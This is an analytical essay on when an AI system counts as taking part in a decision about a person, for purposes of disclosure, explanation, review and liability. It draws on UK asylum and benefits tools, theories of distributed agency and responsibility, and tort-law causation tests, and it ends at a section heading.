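# When Does an AI System Take Part in a Decision? Definitions for Accountability

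## What does it mean for an AI system to take part in a decision?

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant asylum, lend money or offer a job. Sometimes the software produces the outcome alone. More often a person decides after a system has done part of the work, and then it can be hard to say whether the AI took part. If it did, someone may have a legal or moral duty to tell the affected person, explain what the system contributed, look at the case again or pay for the harm. For the purposes of accountability, an AI system takes part in a decision when its contribution is large enough to trigger at least one of these duties, though taking part does not by itself make anyone liable.

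How large is large enough? One decision, told in seven ways, brings out the difficulty. A woman claims a disability benefit. Her file runs to 60 pages and includes a letter from her doctor that supports the claim. The benefits department refuses it. Any of these histories could lie behind the refusal:

1. The AI system refused the claim automatically, and no official opened the file.
2. The system recommended refusal, and a benefits officer agreed.
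3. The system gave the claim a high risk score, and the officer refused it.
4. The system condensed the file to one page and left out the doctor's letter. The officer read the page and refused.
5. The system drafted the refusal, with reasons, before the officer had decided anything. The officer read the draft and sent it.
6. The system chose which claims would get a close examination. It picked this one, and the officer who examined it found a ground for refusal.
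7. The officer read the whole file, decided, and wrote the letter. Software corrected the spelling.

The claimant gets much the same letter in every case. The officer is the decider, the person with formal authority over the claim. The department is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the firm that built the system is its developer. Almost everyone would agree that the AI participated in the automatic refusal and that the spell-checker did not. People disagree about the five cases in between. A recommendation is a verdict, an output that states or proposes an outcome. Summarising the file, choosing what to examine and drafting reasons are upstream contributions, which come before the verdict and may determine it.

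British government departments already work in some of these ways. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, have had a tool that summarises interview transcripts, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) describes another immigration tool, which prioritises cases. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that identifies which claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, to review, and it says that staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

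### Who answers, to whom, and for what

In political speech, "accountability" can mean almost any virtue in a government, but Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it narrowly enough to check against a particular case. It is a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. In the benefit case, the department might have to give its reasons to an appeal tribunal, which could ask why the refusal never mentions the doctor's letter and could overturn the refusal.

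Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, although they can be as informal as bad publicity. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. Transparency also falls short of accountability. A notice on a department's website that it uses AI informs the public, but it does not oblige the department to answer to anyone in particular.

The actor in this account is a person or an organisation, so the officer, the department or the developer owes the explanation, never the software. Philosophers who write about "responsibility gaps" worry that sometimes none of these actors can properly be blamed. Bovens also thinks it "perfectly sensible" to hold actors accountable for their participation in decision-making procedures. For example, a minister can answer to parliament for their part in a European council that no single minister controls. Bovens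 was writing about the European Union, but the same reasoning applies to software. A department could have to answer for the summary it gave its officer, even if the officer was free to decide either way.

A finding that the AI took part can lead to four duties. Disclosure means telling the claimant that the department used an AI system. Explanation means giving the reasons for the decision, including what the system contributed to them. Review means having someone with the power to change the result look at the case again. Liability means paying compensation or a penalty.

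These duties are separate in practice, as British asylum cases show. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when AI summarises their interviews. *The use of Artificial Intelligence tools in asylum cases*, a legal opinion published by Open Rights Group, argues that fairness requires giving claimants the summary as well as notice, because they cannot correct a text they have never seen. A review helps only if the reviewer goes back to the primary record, the original evidence before anyone has summarised, ranked or filtered it. A reviewer who rereads the one-page summary of the benefit file will miss the doctor's letter again. Liability also determines who pays. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that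 deploy their systems.

The four duties need not share one threshold. Including a sentence of notice is a small burden on the department, so a modest contribution by the AI system may be enough to require it. An order to compensate the claimant is a larger burden, and the claimant would normally also have to show that somebody was at fault and that the fault affected the outcome.

### Four stages at which a machine can contribute

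Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each class to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system might therefore gather and sort all the evidence while leaving the choice entirely to a person.

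The risk score is part of analysis because it combines facts about the claimant into a prediction. The summary is also part of analysis, but leaving out the doctor's letter affects acquisition too, because the letter never reaches the officer. Choosing which claims to examine also affects acquisition, since it determines where officers look for evidence. The recommendation is part of selecting a decision, and the automatic refusal covers every stage.

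Drafting is harder to assign to a stage. If the officer has already decided, a draft letter helps carry out the decision. If not, the draft proposes an outcome and argues for it, so it also belongs to the selection of a decision. The text could be identical in both cases, and only the order of events would distinguish them. Knowing the stage also doesn't settle whether the AI took part in the decision. Correcting a letter's spelling and sending an automatic refusal both belong to carrying out a decision, but only the refusal matters to the claimant.

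Most everyday definitions focus on choosing a decision, or on outputs close to that choice. *Definitions*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, lists predictions, recommendations and classifications as the three main types of AI output. The ICO counts a decision as an AI decision even when a person weighs the output against other information, and it says there should be no loss of accountability when AI helps. But a page of facts selected by an AI system is not clearly any of the three outputs.

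The definitions that Custis, Walker and colleagues collected follow a similar pattern. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, described AI systems as making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and a US statute of 2020 used nearly the same words. These texts define an AI system, not its part in a decision, but the outputs they list are mostly answers. The OECD's 2023 revision added "content" to the list, which would cover a summary or a draft. Canada's government went further by covering any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers". That could include every upstream contribution in the benefit case, but the word "assists" doesn't specify how much help is enough. Some later statutes try to define the degree of influence required.

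The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) shows what a focus on the verdict leaves out. Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the pilot gave decision-makers short AI summaries of them. The researchers interviewed 11 users about the risk of over-reliance. None felt that the summary had influenced or could influence their decisions, because it "does not replace any stage in the process". That reasoning holds only if a tool must replace a stage to influence the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues had warned 25 years earlier that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

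The pilot did offer some evidence beyond the interviews. A sample of decisions passed quality checks at a similar rate with and without the tool, and outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly. But technical specialists had read every summary before the decision-makers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show what happens when a summary with a serious gap reaches the person deciding, as happens to the disability claimant.

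Decision-makers with summaries also reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that this is time not spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. The suspicion is fair but unproven, since a good summary can help someone read the full text faster, and users did describe it as a refresher. Either way, the summary changed how people read the evidence, so "it replaces nothing" is a poor test of whether it took part in the decision.

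### What a robust definition has to do

To be useful for accountability, a definition of taking part in a decision must give the same answer when a deployer adds a token human signature or relabels a recommendation as a summary. It must also exclude tools such as spell-checkers, and people outside the deployer must be able to apply it from records.

A human signature does not by itself end an AI system's participation in a decision. Suppose the department keeps its automatic refusal system but pays an officer to click "approve" on several hundred refusals a day. Nothing changes for the claimant, and if the click ended the AI's participation, any deployer could avoid every duty by hiring one such officer. The problem is subtler when the system contributes upstream, because an officer may think hard about a case and still know only what the system passed on. Alsherif and Deen (2026) make this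 objection to the Home Office tools in *AI in Asylum Decisions*. The tools generate text that a caseworker reads before deciding, and requiring a human to sign off does not address that.

The government replies that the signature is more than a formality. The minister Alex Norris said in a written parliamentary answer that decision-makers must read all the evidence specific to the claimant (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers do not have to verify AI outputs against the source. These statements can both be true, since an officer can be required to read the file without being required to compare the summary with it. The question depends on what the officer actually did, so neither the signature nor the rule can settle it.

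The department could avoid having its system counted as taking part in the decision even more easily by renaming the recommendation a "case summary" and ending it with the sentence "The medical evidence does not support the limitations claimed." This would push the officer toward refusal as strongly as the recommendation did. Norris described the asylum tool as "an aid to case working" that decision-makers cannot use to decide a claim. That may be accurate about the design, but it does not show how much the tool's summary influences the decision.

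In another example, an MP asked the DWP in October 2026 how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later IBTimes UK reported the test of a model to pick claims for review. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate, not whether it is fraudulent, and the word "directly" allows for an official between the model and the investigation. But someone who read only the October answer might well have concluded that AI had no part in deciding whose claim the department looks into. A robust definition has to depend on how an output affects the decision, whatever the deployer calls it.

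A definition written to close loopholes can become so broad that it covers every piece of office software, including spell-checkers. If departments had to announce every spelling correction, the notices would appear on nearly every letter and claimants would learn nothing from them. Any exclusion for spell-checkers should depend on a tool's effect rather than the type of product. A writing tool that changes "cannot walk unaided" to "can walk unaided" on a claim form has altered the evidence, even if its makers sell it as a spell-checker.

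Finally, someone outside the department must be able to find out what happened. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, with actors accounting for their conduct after the fact. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who wrote that it involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A definition that depends on what the officer was thinking would be nearly useless to a tribunal two years later. Records can make up for some of that missing knowledge. For the draft, the useful evidence is a timestamp showing that the text existed before the officer decided. For the summary, a tribunal needs both the summary itself and the primary record, because it can't tell from the summary alone that a letter was left out.

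The asylum tools would do badly on this requirement. The pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript, a design choice that the Home Office says was made to reduce technical complexity. Illingworth reports that specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout and failed 45. A summary that leaves out the most important facts gets a lower relevance score, but that score cannot make it fail, so the 22% failure rate is a poor measure of omissions. Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked between April and July at 0.3%. Illingworth's similar figure is an estimate from the monthly caseload, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

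Selection requires the broadest records. One claimant's file may show that a model picked the claim for examination, but checking whether the model picks some kinds of people more often than others requires data about the other claimants, including those it passed over.

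## If agency is spread across people and machines, who has acted?

The usual answer is that a person has acted. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, calls the view behind this answer methodological individualism. It holds that only human beings act, and that computers, dogs and hammers are things they use when acting. On that view, the benefits officer refused the disability claim, and the one-page summary was a tool the officer used. Several theories in sociology, anthropology and philosophy reject this view. They treat agency, roughly the capacity to act and affect events, as something that people and machines can share. This idea is commonly called distributed agency.

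Hanson argues that if an action needs several participants, then the actor consists of all of them, and responsibility belongs to the whole. A student looking up a book in a library's online catalogue, for example, cannot do so without the database and the software. On this view, the officer, the summary and the software that wrote it would have refused the claim together in the benefit case. Noller (2024) gives people a more central role in *Extended human agency*, describing AI as an extension of human purposes and actions rather than a mere tool or a human-like actor.

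### From a ship's bridge to a benefits office

*Where the action is* (Rammert 2008) describes a well-known study of distributed work by Edwin Hutchins, a psychologist and ethnographer. Hutchins watched a navigation team bring a warship into the narrow entrance of San Diego harbour with a damaged nautical system. One person looked for landmarks, another measured angles and another drew lines on a chart, while others counted, passed on figures and corrected them. The team and its instruments worked out the ship's position together, with no advance plan or hierarchy. If someone misread an angle, the person with the chart could do their own step perfectly and still draw the line in the wrong place. Likewise, the officer who reasons carefully from a summary that leaves out the doctor's letter can still reach the wrong answer.

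Government offices divided up their work long before they had computers. *Agency in State Agencies* (2017) describes agency in a bureaucracy as sometimes individual and sometimes collective, always present but distributed differently at each step. It is a chapter in *Distributed Agency*, edited by Enfield and Paul Kockelman.

Rammert uses an Airbus flight taking tourists to Tenerife to argue that the unit that acts is the whole mixture of people, machines and programs. The pilot is one part of that mixture, but the airline planned the route, air traffic controllers guide the plane, and for most of the flight the autopilot measures and corrects its height, speed and direction. The automatic landing system can even limit the pilot's ability to intervene.

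Rammert compares people and machines by grading agency on three levels. Causality requires only having an effect, and a cash machine that hands over banknotes has the same effect as a bank clerk. Contingency requires the ability to act differently by choosing between options. Intentionality covers behaviour that people explain or control in terms of beliefs and goals. Rammert writes that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but its makers can build it as if it did. People do not always act at the top level, since much of what they do is routine. An officer who clicks "approve" on every draft refusal may therefore exercise less agency than the program that selected the reasons.

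*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes how Enfield and Kockelman divide agency into components instead of levels. One group of components is flexibility, which consists of controlling whether something happens, composing it (designing it to achieve an end) and anticipating how others will react. The other is accountability, in a looser sense than Bovens's, which includes other people's praise or blame, the right to act, and the duty to act and to give reasons when asked. Different parties can hold these components. In the drafted refusal, the software composed the letter, the officer controlled whether it went out, and the department had the right and the duty to rule on the claim.

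### Whose words are in the letter?

The sociologist Erving Goffman made a similar division for speech. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party whose position they express and who is committed to it. One person usually fills all three roles. A press officer who reads out a speechwriter's text on behalf of a minister is only the animator.

In the drafted refusal, the department is the principal, because the letter sets out its position, which it must defend before a tribunal. The software is the author. The officer who read the draft and sent it is close to an animator, but could have stopped the letter. Before the department had the system, the officer would have been both author and animator.

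Ministers are bound by letters that civil servants write for them, and a department is likewise bound by a letter that software drafts. But authorship still matters in a refusal letter, because the letter is supposed to give the reasons for a decision. Goffman's author chooses both what to say and how to word it. If the officer has already decided and told the software why, the officer chose the substance and the software supplied only the wording. If the software drafts the letter before the officer decides, it supplies both, and the officer may contribute nothing beyond not objecting.

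The summary raises a different problem because it reports what other people said. The doctor is the principal of the supporting letter, but the software left the doctor's position out of the summary, although no one had chosen to reject it.

### Can nobody be responsible?

Dividing up the work does not settle who should answer when it goes wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. As *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) restates the problem, only moral agents can bear moral responsibility, and current AI systems are not moral agents. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and a machine that operates with some independence interferes with both. So it can seem that no one is responsible for a harm when someone ought to be. The officer did not know that the letter was missing from the summary, and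 neither the department nor the developer could have predicted that omission in that file.

As Köhler presents his view, Sven Nyholm treats human supervision of a machine as a form of collaboration. A self-driving car, for example, pursues a goal according to certain rules, under an authority that can stop it or take over. Nyholm therefore assigns responsibility as philosophers do when people act together. His model is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible, because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult supervises and would step in if needed. By the same reasoning, the person who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible, or the company that monitors its cars and updates their software.

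Köhler agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in these cases but denies that the human and the machine are collaborating. Two strangers walking side by side are not going for a walk together, because they lack a shared intention. Köhler tests Nyholm's claim against the theory most favourable to it, Michael Bratman's. On that theory, two parties share an intention only if each intends that they act together, each intends to do so because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. A self-driving car needs none of this to reach its destination, and the passenger just uses it to get home. A chain of command does not make this a collaboration, since people who act together under orders still need a shared activity. The asylum and benefits tools are even further from meeting Bratman's conditions, because a program can condense a file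 without intending that it and the officer decide the claim together.

Köhler argues instead that people use AI systems as instruments, much as they use working animals. Police dogs and horses act on their own to some extent, yet nobody thinks this leaves a gap in responsibility. Whoever trains a dog for sale must train it well enough for the job and warn buyers of the risks, and whoever uses it must protect bystanders. If either of them fails in these duties and the dog hurts someone, that person is responsible. Köhler thinks AI developers should meet stricter standards than dog trainers because they have much more control over how their product behaves.

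This is a good reply to the responsibility gap, at least for public bodies that use the same system thousands of times. A department cannot predict which summary will leave out a crucial letter, but it can find out that some will. The Home Office pilot, for example, revealed faulty summaries. A department that knows of such errors and still passes unchecked summaries to its officers has taken a foreseeable risk. The comparison with animals is weaker for the officer. A handler can see what the dog is doing, but an officer who relies on a summary sees the case through the system that needs supervision.

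Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, takes a position between collaboration and tool use, arguing that some interactions with machines are social ones between unequal partners and that a machine might bear part of the responsibility for them. The division depends partly on how far each partner can influence the outcome, foresee the consequences and anticipate the other. It also depends on established relationships, such as those between parents and children or superiors and employees, which assign more responsibility to one side from the start. These criteria usually agree when both partners are people but can conflict when one is a machine. A system may process far more information than its user, who often cannot predict what it will do, yet by custom the humans who built it and chose to use it still bear the responsibility.

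Strasser assumes, without argument, that some machines can be minimal moral agents. Even if they can, giving the software a share of responsibility would do little for the claimant, who needs someone to answer questions at a hearing and reverse the refusal. Comparing abilities is more useful for dividing responsibility among the humans. If the system has processed more of the file than the officer knows, and the officer cannot tell what it left out, that is a reason for the department to answer for the omission instead of letting the officer take the blame.

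### Responsibility without fault

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) argues that assigning responsibility for a harm does not require finding anyone who intended or foresaw it. The paper concerns what Floridi calls distributed moral actions, which are good or bad outcomes that arise from acts that are each morally neutral. Intentions do not combine as effects do. If Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a disaster, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause it. In the benefit case, a developer might have tuned the tool to write short summaries, a manager might have set a target for faster decisions, and the officer might have trusted the page. None of these acts is wrong in itself, but together they could have caused the doctor's letter to be overlooked.

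The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the distributed action, in this case the refusal that ignored the medical evidence.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Assign responsibility back to every agent in the network. By default each is equally and fully responsible, whatever they intended.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Floridi's idea of working backwards comes from neural networks, in which training uses the error at the output to adjust the links that produced it. His idea that fault need not be proved comes from strict liability, the legal rule that even a careful manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product. The aim is more to prevent harm than to assign blame. If everyone in the network knows in advance that all of them will answer for a bad result, they have a reason to restrain one another, which may prevent it.

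Everyone starts out fully responsible, but that can change, as two Dutch Supreme Court rulings illustrate. In a 1948 case, a third cyclist had joined two who were riding side by side, the most that Dutch traffic rules allowed. The court held all three responsible because any of them could easily have put things right. In a 1931 case, a fourth ship had moored beside three others on a river where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible because the others could not easily move.

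The difference between the rulings is useful for AI. The developer could have made every summary cite the pages it drew on, the department could have told officers to read all medical evidence in full, and the officer could have opened the file. By the reasoning in the cyclists' case, all three should be held accountable. But if the department gave officers no access to the original file, or only a few minutes for each claim, the officer is more like one of the ships that were already moored.

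Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could prevent, and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, fair warning makes up for some of the unfairness. He also concedes that the rule could make people too cautious and stifle innovation, and suggests incentives for reasonable risk-taking, such as an ethical counterpart to insurance. The unfairness also depends on what responsibility requires of people. Asking a developer, a department and an officer each to explain their part is a modest demand, but making each of them pay full compensation without fault would be much harder to justify. Floridi is discussing moral responsibility, which may lead to legal liability but does not depend on it.

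### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to ask how much agency a model has. They argue that agency arises in social relations, when people or laws treat something as answerable for what it does, rather than being a property inside a system. It can therefore vary with the observer and the setting. They also see a commercial motive for talking about "agentic" AI, because a company that persuades the public that its product acts by itself can shift blame onto the product. They warn that giving AI agents legal personhood, as some scholars have advocated, would invite "agency washing", in which firms avoid liability for what their products do.

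This argument fits Bovens's definition of accountability, under which the software is never the party that answers. But ascription is an unreliable way to find out what contributed to a decision. *Disrupting Agents Distributing Agency*, another chapter of the volume by Enfield and Kockelman, describes a player who missed a shot after a heckle. The people present were sure that the heckle had caused the miss, but the video recording made this much less clear. People can also overlook a real influence. If participation depended on what users ascribe, the Home Office's interviews with its caseworkers would have settled the question in the department's favour.

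### Everyone is in the network

Apart from the argument about ascription, these theories explain well why upstream contributions count. None of them requires a contributor to give a verdict, so someone who misreads an angle, a program that drops a letter from a summary and a model that picks claims for review can all belong to the group that acted. But these theories make it hard to exclude anything. *Material Agency*, an essay on technology and action, gives the strongest version of the principle, that if a technology and a person together make up some behaviour, their contributions do not differ in principle. Rammert points out that the world would never have heard of Descartes's most famous thought without a pencil, paper, dozens of printers and hundreds of philosophy professors.

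Hanson requires that the action could happen only with the participant's help, but this condition gives odd results. The refusal letter could not have gone out without a printer, so the printer would be part of the actor. The officer could have refused the claim without any summary, so the summary may not be. One could reply that this particular refusal, made without knowledge of the doctor's letter, did need the summary. But then the answer depends on how precisely one describes the action, and Hanson gives no rule for that.

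Rammert's levels measure how sophisticated a device is rather than how much it matters, though they look more promising because Rammert sees no gain in speaking of agency for simple tools. A one-line rule that rejects every form received after a deadline has no options to choose from and sits at the bottom of the scale, but it settles the claim. An advanced language model that only corrects commas in the letter changes nothing for the claimant.

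*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) comes closest to offering a sorting test, using a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour. An intermediary passes something on unchanged, while a mediator alters what it carries. Kropp and Renner, who write about a sensor wristband for a child with obsessive-compulsive disorder, find that AI almost always acts as a mediator because it selects, weighs and transforms information. By this test, a scanner would be an intermediary and a summariser a mediator. But a spell-checker also alters text, and the distinction does not specify how much alteration is enough. Kropp and Renner also conclude that responsibility cannot attach to discrete actors, which is hard to apply in a tribunal, which has to summon someone. They do observe that certain actors authorise the introduction of an AI system, and that the system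 is never one of them.

The theories divide an action into roles that someone can check for in the records of a case, but they give no threshold. The table applies those roles to the benefit claim.

| Role | Question for the records | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting information | What determined which facts reached the officer? | The summary tool, which left out the doctor's letter |
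| Composing the reasons | Did the reasons exist before the officer decided? | The drafting software, if its text came first |
| Controlling the release | Who could have stopped the letter? | The officer |
| Standing behind the decision | Whose position does the letter state? | The department |
| Being able to correct the error | Who could have put it right, and how easily? | The developer, the department, and the officer if the file was accessible |
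| Authorising the system | Who chose to use it for this work? | The department's managers |

A tribunal could use the list to decide whom to question and what to ask. The list would not show that the summary affected the decision, because the officer might have opened the file, read the doctor's letter and refused anyway. The second step of Floridi's procedure, finding the network that caused the outcome, depends on whether the summary had an effect. Floridi calls this step conceptually uncontroversial, but in a footnote he leaves the choice of a theory of causation to future work and recommends, on the legal side, starting with H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*.

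## Can the causation tests of tort law show that the AI contributed?

Tort law lets people who have been wrongfully injured claim compensation from whoever caused the injury, so courts have had to develop tests for what counts as a cause. These tests are useful here because they offer ways to decide whether one contribution among several had an effect, which Floridi's procedure takes for granted. However, most of the leading cases concern fires, dust and disease, and a claimant who loses a benefit would normally appeal to a tribunal rather than sue.

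Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, separates whether someone's conduct contributed to a harm, which is a question of fact, from how far the law should hold them responsible, which is a question of policy or principle. The second question includes whether another person's free choice, made between the conduct and the harm, relieves them of responsibility. Wright thinks much of the confusion about causation in tort comes from mixing the two questions.

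### The but-for test

Under the usual test, conduct is a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopts this test in section 26. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court called it a basic principle that claimants must prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. The conduct need not be the only cause or the main one.

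Taken literally, the test counts far too many things as causes. It counts the great-grandmother of a president's assassin, because the assassin would not exist without her, an example Wright takes from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. It also counts the printer that produced the refusal letter, which met Hanson's condition too. Wright therefore tests only the wrongful aspect of what someone did. Nobody is at fault for using a printer, so the printer's role is not tested. For the summary, the question is whether the officer would have refused the claim if the page had mentioned the doctor's letter. This works for liability, but a duty of disclosure can apply when nobody has done anything wrong, so a disclosure rule needs some other way to exclude printers.

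In the benefit case, the but-for test is easiest to apply to the model that selected the claim for examination. If the department would otherwise have paid the claim without a close look, the selection was a but-for cause of the refusal. If the officer had a sound ground for refusing, the claimant lost nothing she was entitled to, but that concerns harm rather than cause. The spell-checker fails the test, since the officer had already decided. The recommendation, the risk score and the draft pass only if the officer would otherwise have allowed the claim.

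The but-for test gives a result for the automatic refusal that is hard to accept. If the system refuses the claim overnight and an officer would have refused it the next morning, the refusal would have happened without the system. The system therefore fails the test even though it decided the claim alone.

### When the officer would have refused anyway

Judges faced this problem in two American cases from the 1920s, *Anderson* and *Kingston*, in which separate fires joined and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so the but-for test gives the absurd result that neither fire caused the damage.

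Wright's alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, which recommends the test to Scottish courts, reports that he proposed it in 1985, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Under the test, a condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Each fire passes the test because, together with oxygen, fuel and a house in its path, it was enough to destroy the house, and those other conditions would not have been enough without the fire.

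The same method works for a recommendation. Suppose an officer refuses a claim whenever the reasons against it add up to at least three points. The officer gives three points to weaknesses in the file and three to the system's recommendation.

- **But-for:** Take the recommendation away. The file still supplies three points and the officer still refuses, so the recommendation was not a cause.
- **NESS:** Make a set from the recommendation, the officer's authority over the claim and the three-point rule, leaving out the weaknesses in the file. This set is enough for a refusal, and it is not enough without the recommendation. The recommendation was therefore a cause, and so, by the same reasoning, were the weaknesses in the file.

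If the recommendation is worth only one point, it is neither necessary for the refusal nor enough to produce it, but it still passes the NESS test. Its one point and two of the file's three points are together enough for a refusal, and they would not be enough without the recommendation. Wright uses this reasoning to explain *Warren v Parkhurst*, a New York case in which 26 mill owners each discharged a little sewage into a creek. No single discharge would have done any harm, but the court held that all the owners had caused the stench.

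The statement that an officer "would have refused anyway" can describe different events. In the example, the officer read the file and the recommendation, and both contributed to the refusal. A hurried officer might read only the recommendation and refuse, although the file would have led to the same result. Lawyers call this pre-emption, as when one fire burns a house down before a second fire arrives. The recommendation caused the refusal, and the weaknesses in the file did not, because the officer never saw them. A careful officer might read the file, refuse the claim and never open the recommendation. The recommendation is then like the second fire and did not contribute, however emphatic it was.

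Under the but-for test, the recommendation was not a cause of any of the three officers' decisions. The NESS test distinguishes the officers, but applying it requires a record of which documents each one opened and when.

Courts have reasoned similarly about warnings that nobody read. In *Safeco v Baker*, a manufacturer supplied inadequate instructions for a fireplace, but the carpenter who installed it badly had not looked at them. The court held that the inadequate instructions did not cause the injury. Wright adds an exception for people who do not try to use a safeguard because they know it is missing or defective. If officers have stopped opening a system's summaries because the summaries are so often wrong, the defects may still help to explain why an officer missed something.

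The missing doctor's letter is more complicated because it is an omission. Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, explains that an omission usually contributes by making a process fail that would have prevented the result. Here, the letter had to reach the officer and then convince them. Wright argues that if an early step is missing, the later steps never come into play and so cannot explain the failure. For example, if a driver never tries to brake in a car with bad brakes, the failure to brake caused the accident and the bad brakes did not. By this reasoning, if the officer relied on the summary, leaving out the letter contributed to the refusal even if the officer would have refused after reading it. The but-for test would find no contribution in that case.

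The table applies both tests to the benefit claim.

| What the system did | Is it a but-for cause? | Is it a cause under NESS? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the claim automatically | Only if an officer would have allowed it | Yes |
| Recommended refusal | Only if the officer would otherwise have allowed it | Yes, if the officer gave it any weight |
| Gave a high risk score | Only if the officer would otherwise have allowed it | Yes, if the officer gave it any weight |
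| Left the letter out of the summary | Only if the letter would have changed the result | Yes, if the officer relied on the summary |
| Drafted the refusal | Only if the officer would otherwise have allowed it | Yes, if the officer relied on the draft to decide |
| Selected the claim for examination | Yes, unless the officer would have examined it anyway | Yes, if the selection led to the examination |
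| Corrected the spelling | No | No |

The NESS test handles overdetermined cases better, but it sets no minimum size for a contribution. Wright's proposal for courts covers any part of the completed causal story, "no matter how minimal", so it can show that an AI system contributed without showing that the contribution was large enough to matter.

The test also depends on knowing what would have been sufficient. People understand fire well enough to say what will burn down a house, but nobody has a comparable law for how benefits officers decide, and the three-point rule was made up. Hart and Honoré did not apply their version of the test to people's reasons for acting, but Wright removed that restriction. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, find ambiguities in Wright's use of "necessary" and "sufficient". Wright concedes that one cannot expect jurors, or even judges, to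 apply the test in its full technical form.

A contribution that passes the NESS test need not lead to compensation. Section 27 of the Restatement Third, quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), treats each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have produced the harm at the same time. But Sebok notes in *Damages* that the section leaves the sharing of liability to a separate volume on remedies. According to Wright, courts generally excuse defendants who prove that the injury would have happened anyway for innocent reasons, but not those who can point only to somebody else's wrongdoing. If the file contained a sound ground for refusal, the claimant would therefore probably receive no money, though she might still have a right to know what the system contributed.

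### The substantial factor standard

The earlier Restatement Second (1965) had a test that sounds better suited to weighing contributions. Under section 431, negligent conduct was a legal cause of harm if it was "a substantial factor" in bringing the harm about and no rule of law excused the person responsible. Section 433 listed things to consider:

- how many other factors contributed, and how much effect they had
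- whether the conduct set off a force that was still operating when the harm occurred, or only created a situation that was harmless until something else acted on it
- how much time had passed.

Under this standard, the automatic refusal would clearly be a substantial factor and the spelling correction would not. A recommendation or risk score that the officer simply followed would count for more than one weighed against ten other findings, and a draft would matter most if the officer had not yet formed a view. The summary and the selection are less certain cases, because both are arguably harmless until an officer acts on them.

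Section 432 would cause more trouble for the summary. It required conduct to pass the but-for test unless the forces involved were "actively operating". Wright objects with an example in which Bob lets one link of a chain rust until it can hold only 150 pounds instead of 200. Carol then hangs 220 pounds on the chain, which would break it even without the rust. The chain breaks at the rusty link, but the section would exclude the rust as a cause because it is a passive condition. A gap in a summary is also passive, so a rule limited to active forces could miss the upstream contributions that are hardest to see.

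The American Law Institute dropped the "substantial factor" standard from the Restatement Third. According to the law firm Morrison Mahoney, the Institute reasoned that something either is a factual cause or is not, so asking how substantial it was turned a question of fact into an evaluation. The Institute also thought the phrase could make the claimant's burden of proof heavier or lighter. The new edition relies on the but-for test, with an exception for multiple sufficient causes and a notion of "sufficient causal sets" that closely resembles NESS. In 2021 the highest court in Massachusetts found the Institute's reasoning persuasive and made but-for the standard in most cases, including those with several alleged causes (Garmisa 2021).

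These are good reasons not to use the phrase as a test of causation, but weaker reasons not to use it as a threshold, because how much influence should trigger a duty is a matter of degree. Colorado's legislature later borrowed the phrase for a statute on AI.

### Material contribution to harm and to risk

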